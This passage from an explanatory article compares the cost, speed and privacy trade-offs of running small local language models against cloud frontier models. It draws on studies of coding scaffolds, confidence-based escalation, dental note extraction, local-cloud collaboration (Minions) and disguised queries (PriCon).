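GPT-6 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2, which is far too small a saving to offset the workflow's extra calls. With these success rates, a workflow using Sol could make only three calls per task before it cost more than Fable 5.2. Luna costs an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2, so a workflow could make 71 calls with it.

Luna's advantage is only 3.7 cents, though, and it disappears if the success rate falls below 56%. If the scaffold took $1,000 of an engineer's time, recovering that cost would take about 34,000 tasks. A workflow that a model writes for half a cent, as in SWIFT, would pay for itself on the first task.

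Discounts can also reverse the result. Anthropic halves the price of Claude Mythos 5.1 for batch jobs, which customers submit together and collect later. The same discount on Fable 5.2 would cut its cost to 6.2 cents, less than Luna's at full price. A single call fits easily into a batch, but a scaffold whose calls depend on one another would have to wait for each batch to finish before submitting the next.

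Providers discount input that they have kept in a cache, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Sol both cost $0.20 per million cached input tokens. Sol therefore has no price advantage on the growing history that an agent rereads at every step, which can be most of the input in a long run.

### What solved programming tasks cost

The number of tokens used per solved task can vary with both the model and the scaffold. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues found that the large open-weight model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in the Pi scaffold and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same success rate. GLM-5.3, also large and open-weight, used 3.5 to 3.7 million in each of three scaffolds. To match Kimi K3's cost per solved task in Pi, GLM-5.3's price per token would have to be roughly a third of Kimi K3's.

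Dan and colleagues give dollar costs only for proprietary models. The average task cost $2.30 with GPT-6 Astra and about $3 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At their success rates of 96.9% and 94.9%, that is $2.37 and $3.16 per solved task. Astra was cheaper per task even though it is OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model, at $50 per million output tokens, and Flash is Google's name for its faster and cheaper models. The two ran in different scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference.

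Kimi K3 would match Astra's $2.37 if its tokens cost about $1.80 per million in Pi, or $0.90 per million in mini-swe-agent. These prices are averages over all tokens, including cheap cached input.

Failed attempts also tend to be longer. For each pairing of model and scaffold, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful one, so an estimate of token use based only on successful runs will be too low. A limit on time or tokens can reduce this waste without losing many solutions. Gemini reached the 50-minute limit on 78 tasks, but its code already passed on 65 of them.

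### Speed and hardware for local models

People who run a model themselves pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens, and they also have to wait for the output. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of several small open-weight models on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card. Qwen 3.5 4B generated about 58 tokens a second and the 27B version about 20. At those speeds, fifty calls of 2,000 output tokens each, run one after another, would take about 29 minutes with the 4B model and 83 with the 27B.

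If a machine as fast as the 4B setup costs $3,000, lasts three years and generates tokens day and night, the hardware costs 54 cents per million output tokens. At 300 watts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds 21 cents, bringing the total to 75 cents, compared with Luna's 50 cents. If the machine works only one hour a day, the hardware cost rises to $13 per million tokens, which is more than GPT-6 Sol's price. Handling many requests at once would lower these costs considerably, and someone who already owns a suitable computer pays only for electricity. Without either advantage, a local model often won't save money.

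Reasoning also adds waiting time. A small model usually does better if it reasons at length before answering, but many questions don't need it. HARISSA therefore has the model answer directly first. A simple statistical classifier, called a probe, then uses the numbers inside the network at the last token of the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. If the estimate is too low, the model tries again with reasoning. If the new answer also looks doubtful, HARISSA can pass the question to a person.

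Alkiek and colleagues first fine-tuned the model to make its internal state better at predicting correctness, so this method does change the parameters. The table shows accuracy and average time per question for Qwen 3.5 4B when it answered every question. MedQA and MedMCQA contain multiple-choice medical questions, and BBH tests general reasoning.

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
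| Direct answer | 78.8%, 9.8 s | 63.6%, 7.8 s | 82.2%, 5.7 s |
| Vote among three direct answers | 80.0%, 29.1 s | 64.6%, 23.2 s | 85.2%, 16.8 s |
| Reasoning every time | 86.2%, 81.0 s | 68.6%, 66.4 s | 90.6%, 44.9 s |
| HARISSA | 85.7%, 33.0 s | 68.5%, 38.4 s | 88.7%, 11.7 s |

On MedQA, HARISSA kept nearly all the benefit of reasoning in less than half the time, and it did much better than voting while taking only four seconds longer. It averaged 33 seconds per question, but about 71% of the questions took around ten seconds, while the rest took about a minute and a half because the model answered them twice.

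Handing questions over to a person also worked fairly well. When HARISSA handed over 8.7% of the MedQA questions, the share of all questions it answered wrongly fell from 14.3% to 9.7%. It would therefore have answered about half of the handed-over questions wrongly.

The paper is about models on laptops and phones, but it reports times only for the A40. A phone that generates ten tokens a second would need almost a minute for an average direct answer on MedQA and nearly eight minutes for one with reasoning. HARISSA would be even more useful there, but its average would still be over three minutes.

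On a machine with enough memory, a larger model may be the better choice. Qwen 3.5 27B scored 88.4% on MedQA without reasoning, in 29.9 seconds. That time may not be comparable, because a model of this size needs about 54 GB in the 16-bit format the paper describes, and an A40 has 48 GB. But the higher accuracy doesn't depend on the timing.

### Extracting data from dental notes

Medical records are an obvious use for local models. Chuang, Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction*, used small open-weight models to extract 19 kinds of information from dental notes, such as diagnoses, medications and how often the patient brushes. Dentists marked the right answers in 1,200 notes. The researchers used 200 to develop prompts and train the models, and kept 1,000 for the final test.

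The scaffold has the same model write and use its own prompts:

1. For each kind of information, the model reads example sentences and a short description, then writes instructions for finding it.
2. The model checks and revises the instructions, and the scaffold tests them on other sentences, for up to five rounds. This happens 20 times, and the scaffold keeps up to three of the best sets of instructions.
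3. When the model processes a note, each set of instructions gets a vote on whether a sentence contains the information. If more than half vote yes, the model extracts it with every set and the scaffold combines the results.

Chuang and colleagues started with twelve models and stopped two that were extremely slow and produced almost nothing useful. Qwen2.5-14B did best. In the table, precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, and recall is the share of items in the notes that the model found. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

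| Qwen2.5-14B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its own prompts | 0.798 | 0.762 | 0.780 |
| After training on the dentists' answers | 0.616 | 0.895 | 0.730 |
| After further training on its mistakes | 0.948 | 0.794 | 0.864 |

The first round of training taught the model to find more items, but also to extract many that were wrong. The second round trained it to favor the dentists' answers over its own errors. About 95% of what the final version extracted was correct, but it still missed a fifth of the items. That may be good enough for research on thousands of patients, but not for listing one patient's drug allergies, for which recall was only 0.69. The scoring was also lenient, since part of a phrase could count as a match for the whole.

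Using several prompts probably helped. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.534 and 0.657 in three runs with one prompt per item, and 0.723 with the full method. Chuang and colleagues didn't run a controlled comparison of the two, and they give no score for human-written prompts.

Chuang and colleagues did not test a frontier model, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy a clinic gives up by keeping its notes local. Among the small models, size did not reliably predict score. Mistral Small, with 22 billion parameters, scored 0.365 without training, about half the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They plan to release the notes after removing identifying details, which would let others run a frontier model on the same test.

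The method is slow because the model searches every sentence for 19 kinds of information, using several prompts. The best model took 21 hours to process the 1,000 test notes on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that rate, the full collection of 26,085 notes from 2023 would take about 23 days. That is acceptable for a research project, but few dental practices own an H100.

### What local processing leaves exposed

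If the model runs on the clinic's own machine, no outside company receives the notes, so none can store them, train on them or lose them in a breach. This protection comes from having the weights, so a large open-weight model also provides it to anyone who can afford the hardware.

The notes are still exposed to anyone who can get into that machine, including intruders and staff who shouldn't see them. The scaffold may add to the risk by saving prompts and intermediate results in log files. The extracted table is as sensitive as the original notes and easier to search. A model trained on patient notes may memorise parts of them, so sharing its weights could reveal private information.

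A local agent's tools can send information out. If the agent searches the web for a patient's rare combination of symptoms, the search company sees the query. Local agents can complete many data-engineering tasks without network access, but a scaffold that relies on web search loses some of the privacy of running locally.

### Sharing the work with a cloud model

When a local model isn't good enough, it can get help from a stronger model in the cloud. Narayan, Biderman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Minions* with questions about long financial, medical and scientific documents. The local model had access to the document, while GPT-4o, the cloud model, received only the question and whatever the local model sent.

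In the first version, called Minion, the two models exchanged messages, and the local model had trouble with long texts and multi-part instructions. The second version, MinionS, avoids both problems by having GPT-4o write a short program that cuts the document into pieces and pairs each piece with a simple instruction, such as "find the total revenue for 2015". The local model handles these jobs in parallel and skips any whose piece doesn't contain the answer. GPT-4o then combines the results or asks for another round.

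The table shows averages over three benchmarks, with GPT-4o's prices from January 2025. Both Llama models are small and open-weight.

| System | Accuracy | Cloud cost per question | Cloud cost per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | 72.4% | 23.3 cents | 32.2 cents |
| Llama 8B alone | 44.4% | none | none |
| Minion with Llama 8B | 63.0% | 0.8 cents | 1.3 cents |
| MinionS with Llama 8B | 70.9% | 4.2 cents | 5.9 cents |
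| MinionS with Llama 3B | 66.2% | 5.2 cents | 7.9 cents |

MinionS with Llama 8B reached 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 18% of the cloud cost. Llama 8B alone reached 61%, so a stricter measure is the share of the gap to GPT-4o that each version closed. MinionS closed 95% of that gap and Minion closed 66%.

Narayan and colleagues count local computing as free, which understates the cost of both versions. Luna's input tokens now cost a twenty-fifth of what GPT-4o's did at the time of the study, so Luna could process the whole document for about one cent, less than MinionS spent on GPT-4o. MinionS still makes sense for questions that need a more expensive model. With the same numbers of tokens, Fable 5.2 would cost at least 75 cents per question if it processed the whole document, and around 15 cents in MinionS.

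Minions wasn't designed for privacy. The full document stays on the local machine, but the local model often sends the useful parts to the cloud. If the question is about a patient's blood test, for example, it sends the result and a supporting quotation.

### Asking a question in disguise

Removing names and numbers from a request before sending it to a cloud model is a common precaution, but the rest of the request can still reveal a lot. For example, if a health authority asks how to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals, the question suggests a public-health emergency even without the hospitals' names.

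In *Ask Without Telling*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much such requests reveal. They used 100 tasks, including logic puzzles, budgeting and programming, that three weaker models couldn't complete alone. The cloud model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, helped with each task and then had to guess the setting (such as hospitals) and the operation (such as dividing up supplies) from everything it had seen.

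The PriCon method turns the task into a different problem with the same solution. Suppose three hospitals need 8, 5 and 7 units of a medicine, but only 10 are available. The local model can turn this into a search for the shortest route through a network, with one step for each hospital. A position in the network represents the number of units handed out so far, and the length of each step represents the harm from that hospital's shortage. A route through positions 0, 6, 8 and 10 gives the hospitals 6, 2 and 2 units.

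The local model rewrites this as a question about routing data between computers and sends it to the cloud. The cloud returns a general method, which the local model applies to the actual numbers. If something goes wrong, the local model sends a follow-up question that uses the same cover story.

The table gives the range of results across the three weaker models. The figures for guesses are the percentage that DeepSeek-V4 Pro got right on its first try. The decoy method hides the real request among 20 false ones.

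| Method | Setting guessed | Operation guessed | Cloud tokens per task | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 94–98% | 95–99% | 0.5–0.7 million | 1 |
| Sensitive values removed | 93–96% | 95–99% | 0.3–0.4 million | 1 |
| 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 11–13 million | 36–40 |
| PriCon | 0% | 0% | 2.3–2.5 million | 7 |

Removing the sensitive values hardly affected the observer's guesses. But with PriCon, the observer never guessed right on its first try, and with five guesses it was right at most 2% of the time. Every method led to correct solutions for all the tasks. PriCon used four to five times as many cloud tokens as a plain request and required several rounds of waiting.

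These results come from a single observer model. Someone who knew how PriCon works and could study many requests from the same user might do better than that model. The provider would also still know whose account sent the requests, and a sudden series of complicated questions from a health authority could itself be revealing.

The experiment also doesn't show that a small local model can create the disguise. One of the three "local" models was GPT-4o-mini, which runs only on OpenAI's servers, and another was the large DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Creating the disguise requires difficult mathematics, and if the model makes a mistake, even a good answer will not solve the original problem.

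PriCon is best suited to problems with a clear mathematical structure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it helps little with a question about the effects of a particular drug, because the answer depends on knowing which drug it is. It also wouldn't help much with most of the questions in Minions, because they ask for facts from a document.

### Contracts and secure hosting

This effort may be unnecessary if a frontier provider can promise to protect the data. In the United States, for example, a hospital can sign a business associate agreement, a contract that sets rules for companies handling patient data. Anthropic also offers US-only processing for Claude Mythos 5.1 at 10% above the normal price.

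Chuang and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they say that extraction from clinical notes "must run locally". Their review of earlier work describes both cloud processing under contract and secure systems run by institutions. A hospital that already has such a contract could reasonably choose a frontier model, especially if missed items could harm patients.

Alkiek and colleagues reply that a contract requires legal review, IT staff and a per-query budget, which many organisations don't have. They point out that rural and independent hospitals adopt AI less often than others. Their point about contracts is fair, but local models need IT staff too. A small hospital that can't manage a contract with a provider may also struggle to maintain a GPU server, fine-tune a model and check its errors.

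Even with a contract, the provider could read the data or lose it in a breach. Some rules also require more than security. Alkiek and colleagues cite American Bar Association guidance that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs.

An organisation can also run a large open-weight model on its own servers, or on rented ones that it controls. This costs much more than running a small model on a single graphics card, but it avoids sending data to the model's developer and loses much less accuracy. With rented servers, the organisation still has to trust the hosting company.
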